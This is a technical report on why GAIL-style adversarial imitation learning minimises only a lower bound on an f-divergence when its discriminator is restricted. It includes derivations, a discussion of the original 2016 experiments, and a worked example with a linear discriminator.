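# Why GAIL-style imitation learning minimises only a lower bound on an f-divergence, and when the gap matters

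## How a discriminator measures the distance between expert and learner

In imitation learning, an agent learns a task from recordings of an expert, without a reward signal. Generative adversarial imitation learning (GAIL), one of the best-known methods, trains two models against each other: a policy, which chooses actions, and a discriminator, a classifier that estimates whether a piece of behaviour came from the expert or the policy. Ho and Ermon introduced GAIL in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2016), taking the adversarial set-up from generative adversarial networks (GANs), which learn to produce images in a similar way.

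If the discriminator can represent any function, GAIL minimises the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the expert's behaviour and the policy's, as it is usually said to do. This divergence is a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Real discriminators are linear classifiers or neural networks of fixed size, so the training objective is only a lower bound on the divergence. The bound can be close to zero while the policy still behaves differently from the expert.

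### Behaviour as a distribution

At each step the environment is in a state $s$, the agent takes an action $a$, and the environment moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on both. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. In ordinary reinforcement learning the agent also receives a reward at each step and tries to maximise its return, the sum of its rewards with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by $\gamma^t$, for a discount factor $\gamma$ below one. In Ho and Ermon's setting, the learner receives no reward. It has a set of recorded expert trajectories and cannot ask the expert for more during training.

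The simplest approach is behavioural cloning, which uses supervised learning to train the policy to predict the expert's action in each recorded state. *A Divergence Minimization Perspective on Imitation Learning Methods* (Ghasemipour, Zemel and Gu, 2019) expresses this as minimising the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the expert's and the learner's action probabilities, averaged over the states that the expert visits. Small errors take the learner into states that the expert never visited, where there are no recorded actions to learn from, and the errors then compound.

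Adversarial methods compare where the two policies go as well as what they do there. The object they compare is the occupancy measure, which records how often a policy visits each state-action pair, with later steps discounted:

$$\rho_\pi(s,a) = (1-\gamma)\big[\,\Pr\nolimits_0(s,a) + \gamma\,\Pr\nolimits_1(s,a) + \gamma^2\,\Pr\nolimits_2(s,a) + \dots\,\big],$$

where $\Pr_t(s,a)$ is the probability that the policy visits the pair at step $t$, counting from zero. The factor $1-\gamma$ makes the values sum to one, so the occupancy measure is a probability distribution. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a pair that the policy visits at the first step and never again has weight 0.1, and a pair that it visits at every step has weight 1. (Ho and Ermon leave out the factor, so their occupancy measures sum to $1/(1-\gamma)$.)

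Replacing a policy with its occupancy measure loses little. *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning* (Chirra, Teoh et al., 2025) shows that, for any reward function of the current state and action, a policy's return is $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the average reward under $\rho_\pi$. The occupancy measure also determines the policy in every state the policy visits, where $\pi(a \mid s) = \rho_\pi(s,a) / \sum_{a'} \rho_\pi(s,a')$. A learner whose occupancy measure equals the expert's therefore acts as the expert does and collects the same return for any such reward function. From here on, $P$ is the expert's occupancy measure and $Q$ the learner's, with densities $p$ and $q$, and $x$ is a state-action pair.

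### The training loop

Let $D(x)$ be the discriminator's estimate of the probability that the pair $x$ came from the expert. Ho and Ermon use the opposite labels, with $D$ as the probability that the pair came from the learner; the formulas here convert theirs. Training repeats three steps:

1. Run the current policy in the environment and collect the pairs it visits.
2. Update the discriminator to classify expert pairs and learner pairs more accurately.
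3. Give each learner pair the reward $-\log(1 - D(x))$, which is large where the discriminator takes the pair for an expert's, and update the policy by reinforcement learning to increase its return.

The second step maximises the average log-probability that the discriminator assigns to the correct label, on an equal mix of expert and learner pairs. A discriminator that always answers 1/2 scores $-\log 2$, and one that is always right and certain scores 0. Adding $\log 2$ puts the zero at the level of a coin flip:

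$$B(D) = \log 2 + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_P[\log D] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_Q[\log(1-D)].$$

The discriminator step raises $B$. The policy step lowers it, since $Q$ appears only in the last term and the reward is the negative of the logarithm in that term. (GAIL also adds a bonus for randomness in the policy, which doesn't affect the argument.) We still need to relate $B$ to a distance between $P$ and $Q$.

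### f-divergences

The Jensen-Shannon divergence belongs to a family that covers most of the measures in this literature. Take a convex function $f$ with $f(1) = 0$. The f-divergence between $P$ and $Q$ is the average under $Q$ of $f$ applied to the density ratio:

$$D_f(P,Q) = \mathbb{E}_Q\!\left[ f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right)\right].$$

If the two distributions agree, the ratio is 1 everywhere and the divergence is zero. It is never negative, because for a convex $f$ the average of $f(p/q)$ is at least $f$ of the average ratio, and the average of $p/q$ under $Q$ is 1. (This assumes that $q$ is positive wherever $p$ is; KL is infinite otherwise.)

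| Divergence | $f(u)$ | In terms of $p$ and $q$ | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL | $u \log u$ | average of $\log(p/q)$ under $P$ | infinite |
| Reverse KL | $-\log u$ | average of $\log(q/p)$ under $Q$ | infinite |
| Jensen-Shannon (JS) | $\tfrac12\left[u\log u - (u+1)\log\tfrac{u+1}{2}\right]$ | $\tfrac12$KL$(P,M)$ + $\tfrac12$KL$(Q,M)$ | $\log 2$ |
| Total variation | $\tfrac12 \lvert u-1\rvert$ | half the sum of $\lvert p-q\rvert$ | 1 |

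In the third row, $M$ is the equal mixture of $P$ and $Q$, with density $m = (p+q)/2$. Definitions of JS differ by a factor of two. Ho and Ermon omit the factors of $1/2$, as do Ke, Choudhury and colleagues in *Imitation Learning as f-Divergence Minimization* (2019). *Some Theoretical Properties of GANs* (2018) includes them, as does this report. With these factors and natural logarithms, JS reaches its maximum of $\log 2$, about 0.693, when the two distributions do not overlap.

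The choice of $f$ matters mainly while the learner is still far from the expert. Shannon (2020), in *Properties of f-divergences and f-GAN training*, shows that for a twice differentiable $f$ and nearby distributions, every f-divergence is approximately

$$\tfrac12 f''(1) \sum_x \frac{(p(x)-q(x))^2}{q(x)},$$

so that KL, reverse KL and JS differ near a match only by a constant factor. Farther away they behave very differently. KL is infinite if the learner never visits some pair that the expert does visit, and reverse KL is infinite in the opposite case.

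### The variational bound

The definition requires the ratio $p/q$, which is unknown. The expert is available only as recordings, and the learner's occupancy measure results from running a policy in an environment whose dynamics may be unknown. However, we can estimate averages under $P$ and $Q$. Nguyen, Wainwright and Jordan (2008), in *Estimating divergence functionals and the likelihood ratio by convex risk minimization*, showed how to express the divergence using only such averages.

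Their tool is the convex conjugate of $f$, written $f^{\ast}$:

$$f^{\ast}(t) = \sup_{u}\, \{\, u t - f(u) \,\}.$$

Here sup is the supremum, the largest value or the limit of ever larger ones. Geometrically, $f^{\ast}(t)$ fixes the height of the line of slope $t$ that just touches the graph of $f$ from below: that line is $ut - f^{\ast}(t)$. A convex function (given a mild continuity condition) is the upper envelope of all such lines, so taking the conjugate twice returns the original:

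$$f(u) = \sup_{t}\, \{\, u t - f^{\ast}(t) \,\}.$$

Now put $u = p(x)/q(x)$ for one particular pair $x$ and multiply both sides by $q(x)$:

$$q(x)\, f\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right) = \sup_{t}\, \{\, p(x)\, t - q(x)\, f^{\ast}(t) \,\}.$$

The ratio has disappeared from the right-hand side. There $p$ and $q$ each appear once, as plain weights. The supremum is still separate for every $x$, with its own best slope $t$. Suppose that a function $T$ supplies the slopes instead, with $t = T(x)$. It may supply the wrong slope at some pairs, and there the right-hand side falls below the left. Summing over all pairs gives

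$$D_f(P,Q) \;\ge\; \mathbb{E}_P[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f^{\ast}(T(x))].$$

This holds for every function $T$ whose values lie where $f^{\ast}$ is finite, so it also holds for the best function in any class $\mathcal{T}$:

$$D_f(P,Q) \;\ge\; \sup_{T \in \mathcal{T}}\, \Big( \mathbb{E}_P[T(x)] - \mathbb{E}_Q[f^{\ast}(T(x))] \Big).$$

The right-hand side is the variational bound. Liu and Chaudhuri (2018), in *The Inductive Bias of Restricted f-GANs*, call it the restricted f-divergence, a useful name because it is a separate quantity with its own minimisers. The gap is the difference between the two sides. It comes entirely from replacing a free choice of slope at each pair with one function from a limited class.

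Shannon derives the same inequality without conjugates. A convex function lies on or above each of its tangent lines, so $f(k) \ge f(u) + (k-u) f'(u)$ for any $k$ and $u$. Let $k$ be the true ratio at $x$ and $u$ a guess at it. Averaging under $Q$ gives the bound. Each pair's contribution to the gap is the vertical distance, at the true ratio, between the curve and its tangent at the guess. A good guess adds little to the gap because the curve stays close to its tangent near the point where they touch.

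### When the bound is tight

The tangent picture also identifies the best function. The line that touches $f$ at the point $u = p(x)/q(x)$ has slope $f'(p(x)/q(x))$, so the ideal choice is

$$T^{\ast}(x) = f'\!\left(\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\right).$$

If the class contains this function, the gap is zero and the bound is tight.

| Divergence | Conjugate $f^{\ast}(t)$ | Best function |
|---|---|---|
| KL | $e^{t-1}$ | $1 + \log(p/q)$ |
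| Reverse KL | $-1-\log(-t)$, for $t<0$ | $-q/p$ |
| JS | $-\tfrac12\log(2-e^{2t})$, for $t < \tfrac12\log 2$ | $\tfrac12\log\frac{2p}{p+q}$ |
| Total variation | $t$, for $-\tfrac12 \le t \le \tfrac12$ | $\tfrac12$ where $p>q$, $-\tfrac12$ where $p<q$ |

Nguyen and colleagues state that the bound is tight if and only if the class contains $f'(p/q)$, but Liu and Chaudhuri point out that the "only if" half fails. A class can lack this function but contain others that come arbitrarily close to it, so that the supremum equals the divergence although no member attains it. This happens in practice when the expert visits a pair that the learner never visits. The best discriminator outputs exactly 1 there, which a network with a finite logit cannot do, but ever larger logits bring the bound ever closer to JS. Containing $f'(p/q)$ is therefore sufficient for a tight bound, but it is necessary only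 if some function in the class attains the supremum. Liu and Chaudhuri also prove that bounded functions are always enough to reach the full divergence, even where $f'(p/q)$ is unbounded.

For GAIL, take the JS row and write the function as $T = \tfrac12 \log(2D)$, where $D$ lies between 0 and 1. Then $f^{\ast}(T) = -\tfrac12\log(2-2D)$, and the bound becomes

$$\log 2 + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_P[\log D] + \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}_Q[\log(1-D)],$$

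which is $B(D)$, the discriminator's score above a coin flip. Training a classifier by the ordinary cross-entropy loss is the same thing as pushing up a lower bound on JS. The best $D$ follows from setting the derivative of $p\log D + q\log(1-D)$ to zero at each pair:

$$D^{\ast}(x) = \frac{p(x)}{p(x)+q(x)}.$$

A classifier usually computes a logit, a real number $\ell$, and converts it into the probability $D = 1/(1+e^{-\ell})$. The logit is therefore $\log(D/(1-D))$, which for $D^{\ast}$ equals the log density ratio, $\log(p/q)$. So GAIL's bound is tight if the discriminator's logits can represent $\log(p/q)$.

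This requirement applies whichever divergence is used. Shannon writes the function as $T = f'(e^{d})$ and shows that the best $d$ is $\log(p/q)$ for every strictly convex, differentiable $f$. One network with output $d$ can therefore serve for KL, reverse KL or JS. If the network cannot represent the log density ratio, it generally leaves a gap for all three, though the size of the gap differs.

The ratio depends on $Q$, which changes throughout training. A discriminator class may contain $\log(p/q)$ for some policies and not for others, so whether the bound is tight depends on both the class and the pair of distributions. If $Q = P$, the log density ratio is zero everywhere, and the bound is tight for any class that contains the constant discriminator 1/2.

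### The exact gap for Jensen-Shannon

The gap has a closed form for JS. Dorent, Golland and Wells (2025) derive it in *Connecting Jensen–Shannon and Kullback-Leibler Divergences* to estimate how strongly two variables depend on each other, but the derivation works for any $P$ and $Q$.

Flip a fair coin. On heads draw a pair from the expert, on tails from the learner. The pair then has distribution $M$, and the probability that it came from the expert, given the pair itself, is $D^{\ast}(x)$. Because $p/2 = m D^{\ast}$ and $q/2 = m(1-D^{\ast})$, the discriminator's cross-entropy loss is an average under $M$:

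$$L(D) = \mathbb{E}_M\big[ -D^{\ast}\log D - (1-D^{\ast})\log(1-D) \big].$$

At each pair this is the cost of using the probability $D$ for a coin whose true probability is $D^{\ast}$. That cost always splits into two parts: the uncertainty of the true coin, which no classifier can remove, and the KL divergence from the true coin to the assumed one. Write Bernoulli$(D)$ for a coin with probability $D$ of heads. With $D = D^{\ast}$ the second part vanishes and the score $\log 2 - L(D^{\ast})$ equals JS. For any other $D$,

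$$\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) - B(D) = \mathbb{E}_M\Big[ \mathrm{KL}\big(\mathrm{Bernoulli}(D^{\ast}),\, \mathrm{Bernoulli}(D)\big) \Big].$$

Taking $D$ to be the best discriminator in the class gives the gap. (One intermediate inequality in the appendix of Dorent and colleagues is the wrong way round in print; the final equation is right.)

Dorent and colleagues also interpret the formula in terms of information. JS is the mutual information between the pair and the coin, which is how much seeing the pair reduces uncertainty about who produced it. A fair coin has a total uncertainty of $\log 2$, so JS cannot exceed that value. $B(D)$ is the part of the mutual information that the discriminator's probabilities capture.

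Suppose, for example, that there is one state with two actions, and that the expert takes the first action with probability 0.75 and the learner takes it with probability 0.25. Then $M$ gives each action probability 0.5, $D^{\ast}$ is 0.75 for the first action and 0.25 for the second, and JS is 0.131.

| Output of $D$ (first action, second action) | Score $B(D)$ | Shortfall from JS |
|---|---|---|
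| 0.75, 0.25 | 0.131 | 0 |
| 0.60, 0.40 | 0.081 | 0.050 |
| 0.50, 0.50 | 0 | 0.131 |
| 0.95, 0.05 | −0.094 | 0.225 |

The overconfident discriminator in the last row ranks the two actions correctly but still scores worse than guessing 50/50. For a tight bound, the discriminator must output the right probabilities, not just pick the likelier label.

The third row is the extreme case of a restricted class, with a single discriminator that outputs 1/2 for every pair. Its score is $\log 2 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\log\tfrac12 = 0$ for every $P$ and every $Q$. The gap is then the entire Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is $\log 2$ if the learner and expert have no pairs in common. Every policy minimises this bound, and the reward is the same at every pair, so it gives the policy step no information about how to imitate the expert.

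Less artificial restrictions have some of the same effect. Suppose a discriminator receives the state but not the action, and is otherwise unlimited. Its score depends only on how often each policy visits each state, so its best score is the JS divergence between the two state distributions. The example has only one state, so that divergence is zero and the discriminator does no better than the constant 1/2.

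Because the average is taken under $M$, the discriminator needs to be accurate mainly at the pairs that the expert or the learner visits often. Errors at pairs that neither policy visits have no effect on the average. Errors at rare pairs have little effect as long as the discriminator's probabilities are moderate, even if the policy ratio implied by its logit is far off. As the learner changes, $M$ changes too, and so do the pairs where a poor fit matters.

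### Why the direction of the bound matters

Suppose that training ends with a score of 0.01. This score is a lower bound on JS, so JS may be anything from 0.01 to 0.693, and the score alone does not narrow this range. A discriminator that always outputs 1/2 would have scored zero even before training began. An upper bound of 0.01 would guarantee a good match. JS is at least half the square of the total variation distance, so that distance would be at most $\sqrt{0.02}$, about 0.14, and the expert's and learner's shares of visits to any set of state-action pairs would differ by at most about 14 percentage points.

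A large score, on the other hand, is good evidence that the learner has failed to match the expert. A score of 0.295 means that JS is at least 0.295, whatever the discriminator class. Dorent and colleagues prove the best possible lower bound on KL in terms of JS, and by their formula a JS of 0.295 implies a KL divergence of at least 1. Concluding from a low score that the learner has succeeded requires a separate argument that the gap is small.

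The gap causes more trouble in training than in measurement, because the policy step lowers the score. The score is the true divergence minus the gap, so the policy can lower it either by bringing $Q$ closer to $P$ or by moving $Q$ to where the discriminator class represents $\log(p/q)$ badly. The gradient combines both effects. *Variational f-divergence Minimization* (2019) makes a related point about GANs, where the lower-bound method adjusts one set of parameters to raise the bound towards the divergence and another to lower it. An upper bound would be better for pure minimisation, because ordinary optimisation could then adjust both sets of parameters to lower it.

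Shannon shows that at the ideal discriminator the bound and the true divergence have the same value and the same gradient with respect to the learner's parameters. If the discriminator class contains $\log(p/q)$ and the discriminator step finds it, the policy step still goes downhill on the true divergence. A constant gap would also be harmless, because subtracting a constant does not move a minimum, but the gap generally varies. With a class that contains the constant 1/2, the gap is zero at $Q = P$, so any gap elsewhere has to open up as the learner moves away from the expert.

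The bound given by the same class of discriminators is never negative, and it is zero when $Q = P$. A learner that matches the expert therefore always minimises the bound, but other policies may minimise it too, depending on the class. If the policy cannot match the expert exactly, for instance because it has too few parameters, the policy with the lowest bound may not be the one with the lowest divergence.

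Comparing occupancy measures introduces another lower bound. Ke and colleagues prove, for tasks of fixed length, that the f-divergence between average state-action distributions never exceeds the f-divergence between distributions over whole trajectories. Averaging over time discards the order of events. If the goal is to match whole trajectories, the discriminator's score is therefore a lower bound on a divergence that is itself a lower bound on the one of interest.

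This holds for exact averages under $P$ and $Q$, but in practice the expert data are a finite set of recorded pairs. Shannon gives three reasons why a trained network misses the true divergence: the class may not contain the best function, gradient training may stop at a local optimum, and the network may overfit the sample from $P$. The first two lower the score, and the gap formula accounts for both. Overfitting can raise the measured score above the true divergence, so the score on samples may not be a lower bound. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) adds that the theorem about the ideal discriminator does not show that alternating training is stable in practice, or that the discriminator's gradients are useful everywhere.

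## The original GAIL algorithm and its comparison with linear methods

Ho and Ermon derived GAIL from inverse reinforcement learning (IRL), which looks for a cost function $c(x)$ that explains the expert's behaviour. A cost is a reward with the sign reversed. Imitation by IRL usually has two stages, finding the cost and then training a policy on it by reinforcement learning. Many IRL algorithms solve a complete reinforcement learning problem every time they adjust the cost, which makes them very slow in large environments. Ho and Ermon worked out which policy the two stages produce and described it without reference to the cost.

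### Imitation as the conjugate of a regulariser

On its own, the IRL problem has too many solutions. A cost of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the expert's. Ho and Ermon therefore use two extra terms: the causal entropy $H(Q)$, which is the average of $-\log \pi(a \mid s)$ under $Q$, and a regulariser $\psi(c)$, which is a convex penalty on the cost function. IRL then solves

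$$\max_c \min_Q \; \Big( -H(Q) + \mathbb{E}_Q[c] - \mathbb{E}_P[c] - \psi(c) \Big),$$

where $Q$ ranges over the occupancy measures that policies can produce in the environment. The solution is a cost that is low where the expert goes and high where competing policies go. Reinforcement learning then minimises the same expression over $Q$, with the cost held fixed.

The expression is convex in $Q$ and concave in $c$, and the possible occupancy measures form a closed, bounded, convex set, at least with finitely many states and actions. Under these conditions the maximum and the minimum can change places. The cost from IRL and the policy that solves the reversed problem form a saddle point, so this policy is optimal for that cost. The entropy is strictly concave in $Q$, so no other policy is optimal for it. Reinforcement learning after IRL must therefore produce the policy that solves the reversed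 problem, and carrying out the maximisation over $c$ first gives

$$\min_Q \; -H(Q) + \psi^{\ast}(q-p), \qquad \psi^{\ast}(q-p) = \sup_c \Big\{ \sum_x (q(x)-p(x))\,c(x) - \psi(c) \Big\}.$$

Here $\psi^{\ast}$ is again a convex conjugate, but of a function that takes the whole cost function as its input rather than a single number. The choice of regulariser determines how the method measures the difference between expert and learner.

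A constant regulariser leaves the cost function unconstrained. If $q(x)$ exceeds $p(x)$ at any state-action pair, raising the cost of that pair without limit makes the supremum infinite, so the only acceptable solution is $Q = P$. Ho and Ermon point out that this requirement is useless in a large environment, because the expert's recordings contain almost none of the possible pairs and matching them exactly would prevent the learner from visiting any others.

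### Linear costs

Another regulariser is zero for costs in some class $\mathcal{C}$ and infinite for all others. Its conjugate is

$$\max_{c \in \mathcal{C}} \; \mathbb{E}_Q[c] - \mathbb{E}_P[c],$$

which is the objective of an older family of methods called apprenticeship learning. Abbeel and Ng (2004), in *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. For driving, the features might record whether the car has just hit another one and whether it is in the middle lane. A policy's return is then the same weighted sum of its discounted feature totals. If the learner's totals are within a distance $\epsilon$ of the expert's, its return is within $\epsilon$ of the expert's for any weights whose absolute values sum to at most one. The learner doesn't need to discover the weights.

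In Ho and Ermon's notation, Abbeel and Ng's class contains all sums $\sum_i w_i f_i$ of features $f_i$ with $\lVert w \rVert_2 \le 1$, and the maximum is the Euclidean distance between the two vectors of average features. Minimising this distance is called feature matching. The class contains $-c$ whenever it contains $c$, and for such symmetric classes the maximum is an integral probability metric (IPM), as Chen, Wang and colleagues (2020) note in *On Computation and Generalization of Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*.

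Syed and Schapire, in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, instead require the weights to be non-negative and to sum to one. The maximum is then the learner's excess cost on its worst single feature. It is negative if the learner has a lower cost than the expert on every feature, so it is not a distance. Syed and Schapire wanted this property so that the learner could outperform a mediocre expert when it is known which features are good and which are bad. Adding a negated copy of every feature allows weights of either sign again.

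A linear class can miss large differences between the expert and the learner. Suppose the only feature is a car's speed, and the expert always drives at 50 km/h while the learner spends half its time at 0 and half at 100. Their average speeds are equal, so the feature distance is zero, but they have no state-action pairs in common, so JS is at its maximum of $\log 2$. Whether this matters for the return depends on the true reward. If the reward is linear in speed, the two returns are equal. Abbeel and Ng show that a reward slightly outside the span of the features lowers the learner's return by at most an amount proportional to the largest error, but the constant can be large. An error of up to $e$ at each step can change the difference between two returns by $2e/(1-\gamma)$, which is $400e$ for $\gamma = 0.995$.

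### The regulariser that gives Jensen-Shannon

Ho and Ermon wanted a regulariser that allows any cost function but still behaves well with limited data. Theirs requires $c(x) < 0$ everywhere and charges the average under the expert of

$$g(c) = -c - \log(1 - e^{c}).$$

The charge is smallest at $c = -\log 2$ and grows without limit as the cost of an expert pair approaches zero, the highest cost allowed. To find the conjugate, substitute this penalty into the supremum. The contribution of one pair is

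$$(q-p)\,c - p\,g(c) = q\,c + p\log(1-e^{c}).$$

Now write the cost as $c = \log(1-D)$, with $D$ between 0 and 1. The contribution becomes $q\log(1-D) + p\log D$, and summing over pairs gives

$$\psi^{\ast}(q-p) = \max_{D} \; \mathbb{E}_P[\log D] + \mathbb{E}_Q[\log(1-D)] = 2\,\mathrm{JS}(P,Q) - 2\log 2.$$

GAIL represents the cost function with a classifier $D$, and the training loop's reward, $-\log(1-D)$, is the negative of this cost. The regulariser's penalty is smallest when the cost is $-\log 2$ everywhere, which corresponds to a discriminator that always outputs 1/2.

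Ho and Ermon conclude that their method, unlike the linear ones, can imitate an expert exactly. They are right for this objective, because it maximises over all functions from state-action pairs to $(0,1)$, so the value at each pair can be chosen independently.

### Where the identity becomes a bound

The algorithm Ho and Ermon ran replaces the free values with a neural network $D_w$ that has two hidden layers of 100 tanh units, so the maximum over discriminators is only a lower bound on JS. On their largest task, where a state has 376 numbers and an action has 17, the network has about 50,000 weights for a continuous space of 393 dimensions.

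The algorithm doesn't compute that maximum either. In each iteration it takes only one gradient step on $w$, with the optimiser Adam, and then one policy step by trust region policy optimisation (TRPO), a reinforcement learning method that limits how far the policy can move at once. The shortfall from JS therefore has two parts:

$$\mathrm{JS} - B(D_w) = \Big[\mathrm{JS} - \sup_{D \in \mathcal{D}} B(D)\Big] + \Big[\sup_{D \in \mathcal{D}} B(D) - B(D_w)\Big],$$

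where $\mathcal{D}$ is the set of discriminators the network can represent. The first bracket is the gap, and only a different discriminator class can reduce it. The second is a training shortfall, which more discriminator steps can reduce if they don't get stuck. In the earlier example with one state and two actions, a discriminator with outputs of 0.60 and 0.40 scored 0.050 below JS. If its class contains the ideal outputs of 0.75 and 0.25, all of this is training shortfall. A discriminator that cannot see the action falls short by 0.131, and all of that is gap.

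To estimate the training shortfall, one can freeze the policy and train the discriminator until its score stops rising. The gap between the lower bound and the true Jensen-Shannon (JS) divergence remains unknown, because calculating it requires knowing the true divergence.

The training shortfall also affects the policy step. In *Model-Free Imitation Learning with Policy Optimization*, Ho, Gupta and Ermon (2016) obtain the gradient of the apprenticeship objective by finding the cost that attains the maximum, holding it fixed, and differentiating the policy's expected cost. The same rule gives the gradient of the variational bound, but only at the best discriminator in the class. With a partly trained discriminator, the policy follows the gradient of a different function. According to the published algorithm and its settings, the discriminator takes 200 to 1,500 steps, depending on the experiment,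 with a policy update after each one.

More thorough maximisation is possible but takes a lot of computation. Chen and colleagues observe that practitioners rarely use algorithms that solve the inner problem precisely before each policy step. They prove that, for cost functions linear in fixed features, alternating gradient steps converge to a stationary point, where the gradient is zero but the divergence may still be high. The maintained software library imitation takes two discriminator steps per round by default and eight in its example. In *Trust Region Reward Optimization and Proximal Inverse Reward Optimization Algorithm*, Chen, Zou and colleagues (2025) avoid alternation because, they say, it makes training unstable.

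Xu, Li and Yu (2020), in *Error Bounds of Imitating Policies and Environments*, describe GAIL as minimising a "neural network distance" rather than the ideal f-divergence, for the same reason. They also distinguish three sources of error that remain even when this distance is the target: the policy class may not contain a good match for the expert, the expert data are finite, and the optimisation may stop early.

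### The 2016 experiments

Ho and Ermon tested GAIL on nine simulated control tasks, from balancing a pole on a cart to making a humanoid run. For each task they trained an expert with TRPO on the true cost and recorded between 1 and 240 trajectories of about 50 state-action pairs each. They compared GAIL with three baselines:

- behavioural cloning, with 30% of the data held out to decide when to stop training;
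- feature expectation matching (FEM), with Abbeel and Ng's class of costs;
- game-theoretic apprenticeship learning (GTAL), with Syed and Schapire's.

FEM and GTAL used the algorithm of Ho and colleagues, which also alternates cost fitting with TRPO steps. All methods trained policy networks of the same size, and GAIL, FEM and GTAL had the same amount of interaction with the environment. On most of the locomotion tasks, this was 25 million state-action pairs, compared with at most about 1,250 from the expert.

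The table gives average scores with the largest set of expert data for each of the six harder tasks. Higher is better.

| Task (trajectories) | Random policy | Expert | Cloning | FEM | GTAL | GAIL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah (25) | −282 | 4,463 | 3,719 | 502 | 870 | 4,840 |
| Hopper (25) | 14 | 3,571 | 3,384 | 3,331 | 3,459 | 3,561 |
| Walker (25) | 1 | 6,717 | 1,599 | 4,368 | 4,688 | 6,832 |
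| Ant (25) | −70 | 4,228 | 3,236 | −5,122 | −3,271 | 4,133 |
| Humanoid (240) | 123 | 9,575 | 5,661 | 5,192 | 5,146 | 10,362 |
| Reacher (18) | −43.2 | −4.1 | −4.8 | not reported | not reported | −8.3 |

On a scale where a random policy scores 0% and the expert 100%, GAIL reached at least 70% in every setting but one. The exception was Reacher, in which a two-jointed arm moves to a target. With four trajectories, GAIL got a raw score of −67.2, worse than random, while cloning got −11.0. An entropy bonus, which Ho and Ermon used on no other task, raised GAIL's score to −32.4. With 11 trajectories the two methods were about equal, and with 18 cloning scored −4.8, slightly better than the −5.0 GAIL reached at its best setting.

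The linear methods failed most clearly on Ant, a four-legged robot. All eight of their scores, across four dataset sizes, were far below the random policy's. More expert data didn't help. FEM's score fell from −2,053 with 4 trajectories to −5,122 with 25. On Humanoid, FEM scored about half as much as the expert with both 80 trajectories (5,093) and 240 (5,192). Cloning did improve with more data on HalfCheetah, from −494 with 4 trajectories to 3,719 with 25. So a shortage of expert data probably doesn't explain the linear methods' failures.

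The linear methods did well on other tasks. With four expert trajectories on Hopper, feature expectation matching (FEM) scored 3,572, the same as the expert, while behavioural cloning scored 51. Ho and Ermon write that GAIL always beat the baselines on the three classic control tasks, but in their appendix FEM scored slightly higher than GAIL in three of the four Mountain Car settings and one of the Acrobot settings. These differences are at most about two points, much smaller than the spread between trajectories.

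danieltakeshi (2017), in *OpenAI's Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning Code*, reran the released code on Cartpole and Mountain Car and got comparable results, apart from a drop for GAIL on Cartpole with 7 and 10 trajectories that may have been noise. For the five locomotion tasks, the published averages cover 50 trajectories but, unlike those for the other four tasks, not seven separately trained policies. They therefore give little idea of how much the results would vary between training runs.

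### What the comparison leaves open

These experiments measure return, not divergence. On Humanoid with 240 trajectories, GAIL averaged 10,362 with a standard deviation of 61, and the expert averaged 9,575 with a standard deviation of 1,751. A learner with the expert's occupancy measure would have the expert's policy, and so the same spread of scores. If Ho and Ermon evaluated both policies in the same way, this learner outperformed the expert but did not match its occupancy measure. The mismatch could come from the gap, the training shortfall or the finite data, and the scores are not enough to separate these causes.

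Nor can they show how much of GAIL's advantage came from its richer discriminator class, because the loss changed as well:

| Loss | Linear in fixed features | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | FEM, GTAL | not tested |
| Classification | not tested | GAIL |

The lower-bound problem also affects the upper row. If every cost in the class lies between $-K$ and $K$, the largest difference of averages is at most $2K$ times the total variation distance. FEM therefore minimises a lower bound on a multiple of total variation, and GAIL minimises a lower bound on JS. To isolate the effect of the class, an experiment would have to stay within one row, for example by using a linear logit in GAIL's classification loss. The gap then has an exact formula. Later large-scale tests change only the discriminator.

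The weights of the best linear cost point along the difference between the expert's and the policy's average features, so FEM can compute that cost exactly. FEM therefore reaches the maximum on its samples, whereas GAIL takes only a single gradient step. GAIL won on Ant and Humanoid despite this less complete maximisation, which makes those results more favourable to rich classes. However, FEM's policy step may have failed to match the average features on Ant. Ho and Ermon report no final feature distances, so the results don't show whether FEM matched the features and failed anyway.

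The features are another possible cause, and Ho and Ermon don't name the ones they used. In earlier experiments by Ho and colleagues, an agent had to catch some moving targets and avoid others, and the true cost was a weighted sum of the same features that the learner used. The linear method imitated the expert almost perfectly, even with 102 observation features. *Non-Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Successor Feature Matching* (2024) describes a method that learns its features during training and matches their averages without an adversary. The method relies on the hypothesis that features which distinguish many behaviours will also span the expert's reward. The paper's experiments support that hypothesis, so part of the linear methods' failure in 2016 may have come from the choice of features rather than linearity.

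## Linear discriminators, where the gap can be computed exactly

A linear discriminator replaces GAIL's neural network with a weighted sum of fixed features $\varphi(x)$ plus a constant, so its logit is $\ell(x) = a + w\cdot\varphi(x)$. The classification loss stays the same. For a small problem, we can then calculate the bound, the true divergence and the gap by hand.

### Steering around a tree

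A car is heading for a tree. The driver can steer left ($x=-1$), go straight into the tree ($x=0$) or steer right ($x=1$). The problem has one state and one decision, so the occupancy measures are the probabilities of the three actions.

| Steering $x$ | Expert $p$ | Learner $q$ | Best output $D^{\ast}$ | Log density ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (left) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.818 | 1.504 |
| 0 (tree) | 0.10 | 0.80 | 0.111 | −2.079 |
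| 1 (right) | 0.45 | 0.10 | 0.818 | 1.504 |

The score of the best discriminator is the true divergence:

$$\mathrm{JS} = \log 2 + \tfrac12\,[\,0.9\log 0.818 + 0.1\log 0.111\,] + \tfrac12\,[\,0.2\log 0.182 + 0.8\log 0.889\,],$$

which is $0.693 - 0.200 - 0.218 = 0.275$ nats.

Now let $x$ be the only feature, so that the logit is $a + bx$. With $a = 0$, the score simplifies to

$$B = -0.55\,\log\cosh(b/2).$$

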